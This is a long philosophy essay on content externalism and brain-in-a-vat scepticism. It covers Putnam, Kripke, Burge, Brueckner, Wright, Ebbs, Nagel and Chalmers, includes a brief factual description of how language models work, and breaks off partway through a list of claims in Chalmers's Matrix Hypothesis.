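# Whether thoughts refer to what their thinker believes they refer to, and what this means for the contents of AI systems

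## What does it take for a thought to be about something?

Suppose someone looks at a glass on a table and thinks that there is water in it. The *content* of her thought is what it represents about the world, namely that the glass contains water. The content determines the thought's *truth condition*, which is how things have to be for the thought to be true. Her thought is true only if there is water in the glass, so it would be false if the glass held gin instead. The part of her thought that she would express with the word "water" picks out a particular liquid. Philosophers use the term *reference* for this relation between a word or thought and the thing or kind it picks out.

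The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1981), in *Brains in a vat*, imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and few people would call the trail a picture of him, so resemblance is not enough for reference. It is not necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" looks nothing like the man. The trail may fail to depict Churchill because the ant did not intend it to. But intending a mark to stand for Churchill requires already being able to think about him, which leaves the question of how thoughts refer.

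Two questions about the woman's thought are easy to confuse: what makes it about water rather than some other liquid, and how she knows that it is about water. An old and attractive view answers both by saying that she has in mind an image or description of water, which determines what she is thinking about and which she can inspect whenever she likes. *Content externalism* is the view that the contents of thoughts depend partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. *Content internalism* denies this. If externalism is right, the older view is wrong, because part of what makes her thought about water lies outside her, where she may never have looked. The classic arguments for externalism date from the 1970s and address the first question, while what a thinker can know about the content of her thought is a separate dispute.

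### Twin Earth

The most famous of these arguments first appeared in Putnam's short paper *Meaning and Reference* (1973). The paper challenges two assumptions. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, two people in the same psychological state cannot use a word with different extensions, but Putnam describes two people who do.

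Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, down to the people who speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain is different. The inhabitants call it "water", but it is not H2O. Its chemical formula is long and complicated, and Putnam shortens it to XYZ. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would suppose at first that "water" means the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.

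In 1750, neither planet had the chemistry to tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar lived on Earth then, and his counterpart on Twin Earth. The two could have been exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and interior monologue, and for every belief Oscar had about water, his twin had a matching belief about "water". Yet Oscar's word "water" was true of H2O in 1750, just as it was in 1950, and his twin's was true of XYZ. So a speaker's psychological state does not, by itself, determine a word's extension.

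The argument depends on that claim about 1750. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, defends it against the objection that "water" then covered any clear drinkable liquid and that chemists narrowed it later. He considers how a speaker might explain the word. She points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". She means to include whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and she assumes that the sample is the same liquid as most of what her community calls water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the explanation. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take an indefinite amount of scientific investigation. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called a flask of XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

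In the 1973 paper Putnam writes out two readings of "this is water" as statements about possible worlds, that is, ways things might have been:

(1) For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the thing "this" refers to in W.

(2) In every possible world, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the thing "this" refers to in the actual world.

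On view (1), "water" has the same meaning in every world, but water is H2O in some worlds and XYZ in others. On view (2), which Putnam defends, a liquid in any world is water only if it is the same substance as the sample in the actual glass, so lakes of XYZ contain no water. This makes "water" similar to "here" and "I", whose reference depends on who uses them and where.

Oscar's body is mostly H2O, so his twin cannot be a perfect copy. Putnam has another example that avoids this problem. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, not beeches. On a planet where people had swapped the two words, his molecule-for-molecule double would say "elm" and refer to beeches. The reference differs because each of them relies on other people who can tell the trees apart, which Putnam calls the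 division of linguistic labour.

### Names

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from January 1970, had already attacked the inner-description picture in the case of proper names. On the theory he opposes, a name refers to whatever fits most of the speaker's beliefs about its bearer, or the most important ones. Many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he discovered certain axioms for arithmetic. In fact Dedekind discovered them first. The theory implies that these people are talking about Dedekind when they use Peano's name, but they seem plainly to be talking about Peano and crediting him with Dedekind's work. Speakers also don't need a description that identifies the bearer. Someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, and nothing that distinguishes him from Gell-Mann, can still refer to Feynman.

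In Kripke's alternative, somebody first gives a thing its name in a "baptism", by pointing at it or describing it. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for whatever the previous one used it for. A person at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to Feynman.

The speaker does not have to know the chain, and can even be wrong about it. Suppose a man picks up the name "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator. Later he misremembers and thinks he got it from Jones, who, unknown to him, uses "Cicero" for a German spy. On Kripke's account the man still refers to the orator, because the name's reference depends on how it actually reached him, whatever he believes about that.

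### Arthritis

Someone could accept all of this about the extension of "water" and still insist that Oscar and his twin think exactly the same thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* recounts that Colin McGinn suggested in 1977 that the argument extends to thoughts, and that Tyler Burge then made the case in detail. Part of Burge's case rests on ordinary practice. When a tree surgeon says "there are elm trees in Bloomington", listeners who take his words at face value also take him to *think* that there are elm trees in Bloomington.

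*Individualism and the mental* (Burge 1979) presents an example in three steps. In the first, a patient has many beliefs about arthritis, most of them ordinary, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

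Burge then imagines the same man with the same physical history from birth up to that appointment. He had the same diseases, pains and sensory stimulation, and he heard and said the same words. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries in his community also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, so the standard usage there includes the actual patient's mistaken use of the word.

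The last step is to interpret this second situation. Nobody in that community uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and the man has no other word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept of arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he therefore expresses a different belief from the one he has in the actual situation. Everything inside him is the same in both situations, but the contents of his beliefs differ because other people use the word differently.

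The arthritis argument goes beyond Twin Earth because it concerns beliefs directly and doesn't depend on hidden chemistry. Its weak point, if it has one, is the first step, which holds that a man who misunderstands what arthritis is still has beliefs about arthritis. An internalist can reply that the patient has his own notion, which also covers thighs, in both situations. The patient's response to the doctor's correction counts against this reply. He accepts that he was wrong, but if he had been using a private notion, he should have told her that she had misunderstood him.

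### What the twins share

Internalists have two main ways to resist the externalist conclusion. One is to say that Oscar and his twin share a single concept, which applies to both H2O and XYZ. Farkas, in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, presents the same move for an example adapted from Burge, where a subject's single concept would cover both shadows and cracks, and calls it the natural way to resist. The dispute then becomes whether people in 1750 used "water" for anything that looked and behaved like the liquid around them, or only for whatever was the same substance. Putnam's evidence for the second reading is that people who learn the chemistry treat the earlier application of the word to XYZ as an error. This is decent evidence about "water", but weaker evidence about words that nobody expects science to make more precise.

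The other reply accepts the externalist's whole case but denies that it settles what matters in psychology. When Oscar and his twin are thirsty, each walks to the tap with a thought he would express as "there is water there", and it would be odd to explain the two walks differently. The twins share *narrow content*, which depends only on the thinker's internal states, but differ in *wide content*, which also depends on the surroundings. Putnam had drawn a similar line between psychological states. A narrow state does not presuppose the existence of anyone but its subject. Jealousy, as people ordinarily speak of it, is a wide state, because a man cannot be jealous of a rival who does not exist.

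The word "I" illustrates what narrow content could be. When Oscar and his twin both think "I have a headache", they think alike in one sense, though one thought is about Oscar and the other is about his twin. Their thoughts share something like a rule that determines, for each thinker, whom the thought is about. The narrow content of "water" might similarly be a rule that picks out H2O in Oscar's surroundings and XYZ in his twin's.

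Putnam considered saying that "water" means the same on both planets despite the difference in reference, but he rejected the idea. If we say that, he asks, why not also say that "elm" in his speech means the same as "beech" in someone else's? An internalist can fairly answer that narrow content was never supposed to be the dictionary meaning of a word. But Oscar's narrow content does not by itself determine which liquid has to be in the glass for his thought to be true. Only the wide content does that, so whether thoughts refer to what their thinker believes they refer to is a question about wide content, whatever else the twins share.

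### The causal constraint

In the 1981 chapter, Putnam proposes a minimum connection that a thinker needs with their surroundings. Under this *causal constraint*, one cannot refer to certain kinds of things, such as trees, without causal contact with them or with things in terms of which one can describe them. A chemist can therefore think about a compound that nobody has ever made, because she can describe it in terms of elements she has dealt with. Because the constraint applies only to "certain kinds of things", it can exempt numbers, which do not cause anything.

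Putnam supports the constraint by imagining another planet, where people like us have never seen or imagined a tree. A passing spaceship drops a picture of one. The inhabitants puzzle over it, and one of them comes to have a mental image exactly like ours of a tree. Putnam denies that this image represents a tree. One could object that the picture causally connects the image to real trees, so he gives a second version in which the "picture" is only spilled paint, from a ship whose builders knew nothing of trees. The mental image is the same, but it now has no connection with trees. The argument depends on this second version. To reject it, one has to hold that a mental image, or a feeling of understanding, can represent trees by itself, which Putnam compares to the belief that a true name has a magical tie to its bearer.

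The causal constraint makes contact with trees necessary for referring to them, but not sufficient. Kripke gives counterexamples to sufficiency in his lectures. A causal chain may run from children's use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but the children probably do not refer to the saint. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is causally connected to the emperor, but he does not refer to the emperor when he uses the name for his pet. Kripke is unsure about a third case, in which a teacher who needs a name tells his class that "George Smith" squared the circle. The teacher's neighbour happens to have that name, but it seems doubtful that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour.

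So the constraint can show that a thinker is *not* thinking about trees. Putnam uses it this way when he argues that a brain that had always been in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences, could not think that it was a brain in a vat. But showing that a thinker *is* thinking about trees requires a further premise about which causal links count, and theories of what fixes content differ over what that premise should be. Kripke does not claim to have such a premise. He offers "a better picture" than the description theory, and he takes for granted that the speaker intends to keep the same reference.

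### When reference fails and nobody notices

In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen body must be disturbing the orbit of Uranus. He later proposed another unseen planet, which came to be called "Vulcan", to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but there is no such planet. Nothing in Le Verrier's confidence or in how he used the two names showed that only "Neptune" referred to anything. Kripke makes a similar point with the biblical story of Jonah. The scholars he cites regard nearly all of the story as legend, but still hold that the legend is about a real prophet. A believer's state of mind could have been just the same if the legend had been about nobody.

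On one influential theory, a name contributes its bearer, the object itself, to the content of a sentence. On this view, "Vulcan" contributes nothing because it has no bearer, and someone who says to herself that Vulcan is hot only seems to herself to be thinking a complete thought.

Words for natural kinds can also rest on a false assumption. People use "water" and "cat" on the assumption that the things they apply each word to share some underlying nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views of what follows if they don't. On the *presuppositional* view, the word depends on that assumption, so it is true of nothing, and a person who uses it in a sentence expresses no content. On the *holistic* view, almost any belief about a kind can turn out false and the word will still apply to the things people have always applied it to.

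Putnam's robot cats example belongs to the holistic side. In it, we discover that the creatures we call cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. Jerrold Katz held that we should then say there are no cats. Putnam replies that people would say "cats have turned out to be robots", and that "there are no cats" fits a different discovery, that everyone had been suffering from a collective hallucination. He similarly says that if the liquid in our lakes had turned out to have no common structure, anything with enough of the familiar surface properties would have been water. A mild version of this has happened with jade. The word applies to two minerals with quite different chemistry, jadeite and nephrite, and nobody concludes that nothing is jade.

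Where there are samples, then, usage supports Putnam's view. The hallucination case is harder because the word has nothing to apply to, but Burge thinks that thoughts can have content even then. In his view, a community without any water could still think about water, and have a meaningful word for it, if its members theorised that H2O existed and had been in contact with hydrogen and oxygen.

If the presuppositional view is right, a thinker who is badly wrong about its surroundings may lack some of the thoughts it believes it has. The holistic view implies instead that it has ordinary thoughts, many of them true, about things whose nature it has misjudged.

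### What a language model is

Similar questions arise about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network transforms these lists through many layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its *activations*. It then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the main stage of training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.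 Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. Many current models also take in images, and can search the web or run code.

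## Can a thinker prove that it is not a brain in a vat?

Putnam held that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think that it was one. He used this consequence of the causal constraint against an old sceptical worry. In his *Meditations*, Descartes wondered whether he might be dreaming, and then whether a powerful demon might be causing all his experiences. Philosophers now usually replace the demon with a computer, which stimulates a brain in a vat of nutrients so that it has exactly the experiences of someone living an ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* (Brueckner, 2004) explains that they do so because the demon's victim is a mind in a world without matter, which anyone who thinks that minds are physical systems will consider impossible.

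The sceptic's argument is short. Take anything I believe about the world around me, such as that I have hands.

(1) I know that I have hands only if I know that I am not a brain in a vat.

(2) But I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat.

(3) So I do not know that I have hands.

Premise (1) relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that another follows from it, is in a position to know the other too. Premise (2) relies on the claim that my experience would be the same in the vat, so nothing I see or feel is evidence that I'm not in one. The argument applies equally well to nearly everything I believe about my surroundings.

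The sceptic's argument also assumes that a belief has the same content in the vat as outside it, since the brain in the vat is supposed to share my belief that I have hands, and to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that externalists have no reason to grant this assumption, because on their view two thinkers can receive the same stimulation and still have different beliefs.

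### Putnam's version of the story

Putnam's 1981 chapter changes the usual story, in which an evil scientist removes someone's brain and connects it to a computer. In his version, every sentient being is and always has been a brain in a vat, and the machinery that tends the brains came into existence by chance. The computer gives the brains a collective hallucination, so that when one has the experience of speaking, another has the experience of hearing it.

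The scientist's absence matters because the brain might otherwise pick up words from him, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* notes. Its word "tree" could then refer to real trees, in the way that names refer through Kripke's chains. Machinery that arose by chance has no designer who ever saw a tree. The British philosopher Crispin Wright gives a reason for the larger scale in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (1992). A scientist might not want to deceive his victim, and most of the information he feeds it could be true. But if the world contains only brains, vats and machinery, almost everything we believe about the physical world is false. A sceptic who uses Putnam's story therefore needs fewer extra assumptions.

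What happens when one of these brains thinks "there is a tree in front of me"? By the causal constraint, its thought is not about trees. Putnam suggests three things that its word "tree" might refer to instead:

- trees in the image, which Brueckner takes to be the brain's own succession of experiences;
- the electrical impulses that cause its tree-like experiences;
- the features of the computer program that cause those impulses.

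Brueckner finds the program features most plausible because the same features recur whenever the brain has tree-like experiences, so they play much the same part in its use of "tree" as trees play in ours. On all three suggestions, the brain's thought "there is a tree in front of me" is true when it has the matching experience, whereas the sceptic assumed it would be false. David Chalmers has argued on different grounds that a thinker in a vat is mostly right. Putnam also allows that the brain's words may mean nothing.

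Putnam then applies the same reasoning to "brain" and "vat". When the brains think "we are brains in a vat", they mean at most that they are brains in a vat in the image, or something of that kind. That is false, because in the image they are ordinary people with bodies. So if we are brains in a vat, our sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false. Putnam concludes that the sentence is necessarily false, and compares it to "I do not exist", which nobody can truly say.

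This argument is missing steps. It shows that a brain in a vat would express a falsehood with those words, but the falsehood would not be that it is a brain in a vat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, a later entry with the same title as Brueckner's, calls the result so far irrelevant to whether we are brains in a vat. Philosophers have been trying to supply the missing steps ever since.

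### Brueckner's disjunctive argument

Brueckner's 1986 argument covers both the possibility that I am a brain in a vat and the possibility that I am not. Here, "brain in a vat" means a brain that has always been in one, with machinery that arose by chance. Such a brain speaks "vat-English", which a listener could not tell apart from English. "Brain\*" and "vat\*" stand for whatever the words "brain" and "vat" refer to in vat-English, such as certain program features.

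(a) Either I am a brain in a vat and speak vat-English, or I am not one and speak English.

(b) If I am a brain in a vat, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am a brain\* in a vat\*.

(c) If I am a brain in a vat, I am not a brain\* in a vat\*.

(d) So if I am a brain in a vat, that sentence of mine is false.

(e) If I am not a brain in a vat, the sentence is true if and only if I am a brain in a vat.

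(f) So if I am not a brain in a vat, the sentence is false.

(g) So whichever I am, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false.

Line (c) is plausible if the words refer to program features, because a brain is not a program feature inside another program feature. It is less obvious if they refer to electrical states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "we are brains in a vat" might then be true just when the brains are in a certain electronic state, and they could well be in that state. The natural reply is that the relevant state is the one that would make a brain seem to itself to be in a vat, and that the computer never produces it. But this reply adds to the story, and it would be better not to depend on it.

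The larger gap comes after (g), which is a claim about a sentence. Brueckner needs a further premise to get from there to the conclusion that I am not a brain in a vat:

(T) My sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat.

This is an instance of *disquotation*, in which a speaker uses her own words to state what those words refer to, or her own sentence to state when that sentence is true. Brueckner argued in 1986 that disquotation, though normally trivial, is not trivial here. If I am a brain in a vat, the correct account of my sentence is the one involving brains\* and vats\*. Disquotation gives the correct account only if I speak English. So I would have to know that I am not a brain in a vat before I could rely on (T), but that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

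### Does disquotation beg the question?

David Christensen replied in 1993 that disquotation is valid in both English and vat-English, and that a speaker can know she speaks her own language without knowing which of the two it is. A speaker of English who says "my word 'brain' refers to brains" tells the truth. So does a speaker of vat-English, because "brains" at the end of her sentence refers to the same things as the quoted word. The sentence would be false only if the quoted word came from one language and the rest of the sentence from the other, and a speaker with only one language cannot mix them that way.

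Brueckner also objects that I may know only that the sentence "'snow' refers to snow" is true in my language, whatever it means, without knowing that "snow" refers to snow. Wright replies that plenty of people know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" names the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. They can't identify him, but they can still use the name and know what they can say with it. In the same way, I can know that "snow" refers to snow even if externalism implies that I may not know which kind of stuff snow is.

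Brueckner later accepted this. He came to treat knowledge of disquotation as part of understanding one's own language, whatever that language is and whatever sort of thing one is. That seems right, and it removes his original objection to (T).

But a related doubt remains. Suppose a brain in a vat goes through the same sentences in the same order. It also reaches a true conclusion, that it is not a brain\* in a vat\*. This should not comfort it, because it *is* a brain in a vat. Perhaps I have done no better. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this doubt as decisive. It argues that I can know that (T) expresses some truth, but I cannot know which truth until I know which language I am speaking.

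Brueckner thinks the worry is confused. If people on Alpha Centauri used the same sentences to prove that muons move rapidly, that wouldn't change what I had proved with them. Thorpe and Wright agree in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, and try to explain why the worry is tempting. They imagine an eighteenth-century chemist who knows that water combines hydrogen and oxygen but not in what proportions. He calls one possible compound, H2O, "acqua", and another, H2O2, "hydra". According to externalism, when he thinks that water flows in the Thames, he is thinking that acqua flows in the Thames, but he cannot discover this by reflection. So in a real sense, a person can fail to tell which of two thoughts she is having.

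The chemist can wonder about it, though, because he has a word for each compound. A brain in a vat cannot think "I have shown that I am not a brain\* in a vat\*, but have I shown that I am not a brain in a vat?", because it has no way of thinking about real vats. If I can understand the question, then I have a concept that the brain lacks, and my proof used that concept. This is a good reply, but it depends on the premise that the brain really does lack the concept.

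### The simple argument

A shorter reconstruction makes it easier to examine that premise:

(A) If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.

(B) My word "brain" does refer to brains.

(C) So I am not a brain in a vat.

Unlike the disjunctive argument, this one assumes only one thing about what the envatted brain's words refer to, which is that they do not refer to brains. They might refer to experiences, to program features, or to nothing. Wright's own reconstruction has the same advantage. He argues that his language disquotes and that the envatted brain's language has no expression for brains in vats, so the two languages are different.

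Premise (B) is an instance of disquotation. Philosophers often state the argument with "tree" in place of "brain", which raises an extra difficulty. If "'tree' refers to trees" requires that there are trees, then I cannot know it without knowing that my world contains trees. Brueckner tries to avoid this by claiming only that *if* my word "tree" refers, it refers to trees. According to the later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this may not help. On the presuppositional view of natural kind words, if there were no such kind as trees, "tree" would contribute nothing to any sentence, so Brueckner's conditional would be as empty as the original claim. This is less of a problem for the version with "brain", because brains exist whether or not the sceptic's story is true.

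That advantage comes with a problem for premise (A). If there are brains and vats in the story, one could say that the brain does have causal contact with them, since it is a brain and could not think without its vat. Putnam replied that the vat's contribution is the same for every word the brain uses. It sustains the use of "tree" and "Tuesday" as much as the use of "vat", so it cannot be what would make "vat" in particular refer to vats. The reply is convincing, but it means that the bare causal constraint, which rules out reference where there is no causal contact at all, is not quite enough. Premise (A) must also require the right sort of contact. Wright emphasises that this is still much weaker than a theory of which causal relations determine reference.

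### Premise (A) without any empirical beliefs

The sceptic invites me to set aside everything I believe on the strength of experience. If I do, can I still assert (A)?

It helps to put the argument in symbols. Let V be "I am a brain in a vat" and R be "my word 'brain' refers to brains". The simple argument is then

V → ¬R, R, therefore ¬V,

which is valid. The defence of disquotation was that R holds whichever language I speak and wherever I am. So it holds on the supposition that I am in a vat, and I should accept V → R. This does not contradict (A), because V → R and V → ¬R can both be true if V is false. But it makes one ask what could lead me to accept V → ¬R as well. Gary Ebbs, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes at length, thinks that nothing could. A thinker who reasons strictly a priori, without drawing on experience at all, and who accepts disquotation, should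 say that if she is a brain in a vat then her word "brain" refers to brains. That conditional is useless for proving (C).

Bob Hale raises a similar objection to Wright's reconstruction. Wright needs the premise that "brain-in-a-vat" does not refer to brains in vats in the brain's language. Anyone who asserts this without contradicting the principle of disquotation must be speaking a different language from the brain's. So she is assuming that she is not a brain in a vat, which makes the proof circular. Defining vat-English as the language of brains in vats doesn't help, because the definition leaves open whether she is speaking it.

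A defender could try to derive (A) without describing the brain's language from outside. In my own language, whatever it is, I can say that my word "brain" refers to brains only if I have had the right sort of contact with them, and that someone who has always been in a vat has had no such contact. These two claims imply (A), but the second seems to require some knowledge of what brains are.

Brueckner considers a difficulty for the version of the argument that uses trees. If cats could turn out to be robots, as Putnam himself held, then for someone who has suspended all her empirical beliefs, trees could turn out to be features of a computer program. A brain in a vat would then have had plenty of contact with trees, and its word "tree" would refer to them.

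Brueckner replies that the sceptic loses whether or not trees are program features. If they are not, the objection fails. If they are, I could be a brain in a vat and still be surrounded by trees, so the sceptic can no longer use the vat to threaten my belief that there is a tree in the garden. This is a fair answer to the sceptic, but in the second case the argument does not show that I am not a brain in a vat. It shows only that being one would make fewer of my beliefs false than the sceptic claims. Rinner, in *Brains in Vats and Semantic Externalism*, concludes that neither of Brueckner's arguments shows that externalism is inconsistent with our always having been brains in vats, although he allows that the two may still be inconsistent.

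A more modest argument avoids the difficulty by taking a premise from the sceptic. Her argument depends on my knowing that if I have hands, I am not a brain in a vat. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that I cannot know this unless I have the concept of a brain in a vat. By the causal constraint, no brain in a vat has that concept, so I am not one, and I know this by having worked it out. The sceptic therefore cannot also claim that I do not know it. I can use this argument without believing her premise, since I only want to show that her premises cannot all be true.

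Thorpe and Wright think this works against an opponent, but they do not think that winning the debate amounts to having a proof. Someone with an open mind about whether she is a brain in a vat needs a reason to believe that she has the concept, and it is disputed whether warrant for the premises carries over to the conclusion. They find the charge that Putnam's argument begs the question "not proven", because the sceptic's story was never supposed to threaten a thinker's ability to have contentful thoughts and to say what they are.

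### Ebbs: starting from what we already believe

In 1981, Putnam described his procedure as neither empirical nor a priori, but as having elements of both, so he had not promised an argument that works without any empirical beliefs. Ebbs accordingly gives up trying to prove by pure reflection that a thinker is not a brain in a vat.

His first main reason is that the sceptic's story depends on an empirical discovery. Aristotle thought the brain's function was to cool the blood, and it took empirical work to discover that it is the centre of the nervous system. Without that discovery we would have no grounds for thinking that a brain in a vat could have experiences like ours, so a thinker who really suspended all her empirical beliefs would have no reason to take the story seriously. His second main reason is that someone who has no beliefs about what trees are, and who never calls anything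 a tree, is not a competent user of the word "tree". She could be competent even if all her beliefs about trees were false, but she must have some idea of what she can use the word to say. Externalists draw their evidence from the ordinary practice of taking competent speakers at their word, and a speaker who has suspended all her empirical beliefs no longer takes part in that practice.

On Ebbs's reading, we start with our existing picture of the world, including what we believe about brains, computers and reference. On reflection, we see that the sceptic's hypothesis could not be true of anyone able to consider it, even though our picture at first seems to leave it open. The premises are what Putnam called "contextually a priori". They could be revised, but they are so basic to our present theory that we cannot specify even a minimally plausible way for them to be false. Putnam defended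 a similar position in 1998, when he complained that the sceptic's talk of computers, brains and electrical impulses is "simply stolen from our world picture".

This reading still leaves the sceptic one good strategy, which is to start from our beliefs and show that they undermine themselves. She could say that, according to our own neuroscience, experience depends only on how the brain is stimulated, and infer that we might always have been in a vat. Putnam's argument answers that challenge, because our beliefs about reference block the inference. It does not answer someone who refuses to start from any beliefs, though it is hard to see how that person could have stated the hypothesis. The argument is most convincing on this reading, but it falls well short of a proof from premises that a sceptic would have to accept.

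### Recent envatment

Suppose scientists drugged me last night, took out my brain and connected it to a computer, and my experience this morning continues smoothly from yesterday's. My words would still mean what they meant yesterday, at least for a while. "Brain" would refer to brains and "vat" to vats, so my thought that I am a brain in a vat would be true. No argument from the causal constraint can rule out this case. Wright held in his 1992 paper that Putnam's argument is sound but does not refute the nightmare scenario in the way we would like.

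Christensen thought that recent envatment raises a sceptical problem as powerful and plausible as the one raised by Putnam's story of lifelong envatment. Thorpe and Wright disagree. If my brain went into the vat last night, most of what I learned before then is still knowledge, including that a week ago no surgeon was close to being able to remove a living brain undamaged. I can use that knowledge to dismiss the idea that I was recently envatted. I could not use it against lifelong envatment, because if I had always been in a vat, I could never have learned anything about surgeons.

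Thorpe and Wright argue that an effective sceptical story may use only concepts that I would have if it were true, must discredit any belief that I could bring against it, and must offer some explanation of my experiences to compete with the ordinary one. A bare suggestion that all my beliefs about the world are false offers no such explanation. They compare it to a junior detective who says that perhaps the chief suspect didn't do it, but has no other suspect to propose. Brueckner mentions another possibility, that the computer stimulates my brain at random. Then my words would have no stable causes to refer to, and my sentences would express no thoughts, but I would not be considering a sceptical argument either.

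One story seems to satisfy all of the conditions. Thorpe and Wright suppose that my brain went into the vat after a normal upbringing, and recently enough that my words have kept their meanings. But since then, the computer has given me all my beliefs about the limits of medicine. Thorpe and Wright leave readers to consider this case and take no stand on whether a fully effective sceptical story is possible. If this one works, externalism does not defeat scepticism about the external world, but only means that the sceptic must choose her example more carefully.

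### Truths that a thinker cannot think

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accepts for the sake of argument that a brain in a vat cannot think that it is one. He says that this only changes how he should express his doubt. He must now say that perhaps he cannot even think the truth about what he is, because he lacks the necessary concepts and cannot acquire them. He considers this doubt a clear case of skepticism.

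Nagel's reply bears on Putnam's main aim, which was to refute metaphysical realism. This is the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and has exactly one true and complete description. A realist of this kind has to allow that even our best possible theory might be badly wrong, and Putnam meant the vat to stand for every such possibility. Thorpe and Wright doubt that refuting the vat story would be enough to refute realism. The realist cares about what could have been, and Putnam shows at most that we *are not* brains in a vat. It does not follow that we could not have been, so Putnam was wrong to use the word "necessarily".

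Thorpe and Wright also restate Nagel's worry using as few concepts as possible. Our position in the world may prevent us from referring to some of its objects and properties. We would then be unable to have true thoughts about the facts that involve them, though knowing those facts would matter enormously to us. This version uses concepts of logic, thinkers, reference and what matters, without mentioning vats, computers, or even causes or space. They call the predicament "Cosmic Ignorance", and someone could be in it even if nearly all their everyday beliefs were true.

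Ebbs replies that an externalist cannot give this worry any content. The worry relies on the idea that some other being might stand to us as we stand to the envatted brain. Ebbs compares this idea with how people actually gain new concepts. A person who learns Danish or Chinese may come to have thoughts that she could not have had before, some of them surprising. But speakers of those languages share her space and time and are in causal contact with many of the same kinds of things. Nothing she learns from them gives her a reason to think that all of her earlier thoughts were parochial in the way the brain's are. Thoughts as alien to us as ours are to the brain would require a practice of applying words to "objects" that nobody could describe by way of things in our space and time. Ebbs argues that someone who accepts the causal constraint cannot make sense of such a practice.

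Whether this succeeds depends on how much the causal constraint rules out. It plausibly prevents us from referring to a particular alien object, or from having a word for a kind of alien object, but it is much less clear that it prevents us from saying in general terms that alien objects exist. Suppose the envatted brain's words do refer, for example to features of its program. Then it has as good a claim as we do to understand "refer", "thing" and "not". If it thinks "there are things to which I cannot refer", its thought seems to be true, and any trees outside the laboratory are among the things that make it true. To rule this out, Ebbs needs the stronger principle that even the most general hypothesis has content only if we can fill in its details from our own surroundings.

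Putnam's 1994 reply to Wright was similar to Ebbs's. He asked for more detail about what our predicament might be, and argued that any detail would rely on notions, such as cause and space, that we would lack if we were in it. The bare formulation avoids this objection because it gives no such detail, but for the same reason it cannot undermine any particular belief. Someone who takes it seriously has to admit that there may be facts about her situation that she has no way of thinking about, but she has no less reason than before to think that she has hands.

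## Would the beliefs of someone in a simulation be mostly true?

Putnam wanted to show that I am not a brain in a vat. Another answer to the sceptic leaves open whether I am, and holds that even if I have lived in a computer simulation all my life, my belief that there is a table in front of me may be true. The sceptic claims that I know I have hands only if I know that I am not in a vat. This seems right because we assume that a brain in a vat has no hands. But if someone who has always lived in a simulation does have hands, I can know that I have hands without knowing whether I live in a simulation.

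Putnam came close to this answer when he suggested that when a brain in a vat says "tree", the word might refer to features of its program. Chalmers (2003) reached it by another route and developed it into a full reply to the sceptic in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. He wrote the paper for the website of the film *The Matrix*, whose hero, Neo, lies in a pod while machines give him the experiences of life in a city in 1999.

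Chalmers thinks that Putnam's proof does not address the main sceptical worry. Even if "brain" refers only to things in the world I perceive, so that I cannot truly think that I am a brain in a vat, the sceptic can say instead that I am in *a matrix*, which Chalmers defines as an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. Words like "computer" and "simulation" do not seem to change their reference with the speaker's surroundings as "water" does, and it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for them. So a thinker in a vat could truly think that it was in a simulation. Putnam could rule this out only if externalism held for every word, which the standard arguments do not show.

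### A hypothesis about what the world is made of

Chalmers's Matrix Hypothesis says that I have always had a mind that receives its inputs from a matrix and sends its outputs to it. He argues that this amounts to a combination of three claims:

- Beings outside physical space and time created it and everything in it.
- Physical processes consist of computations, at a level beneath the particles of physics.
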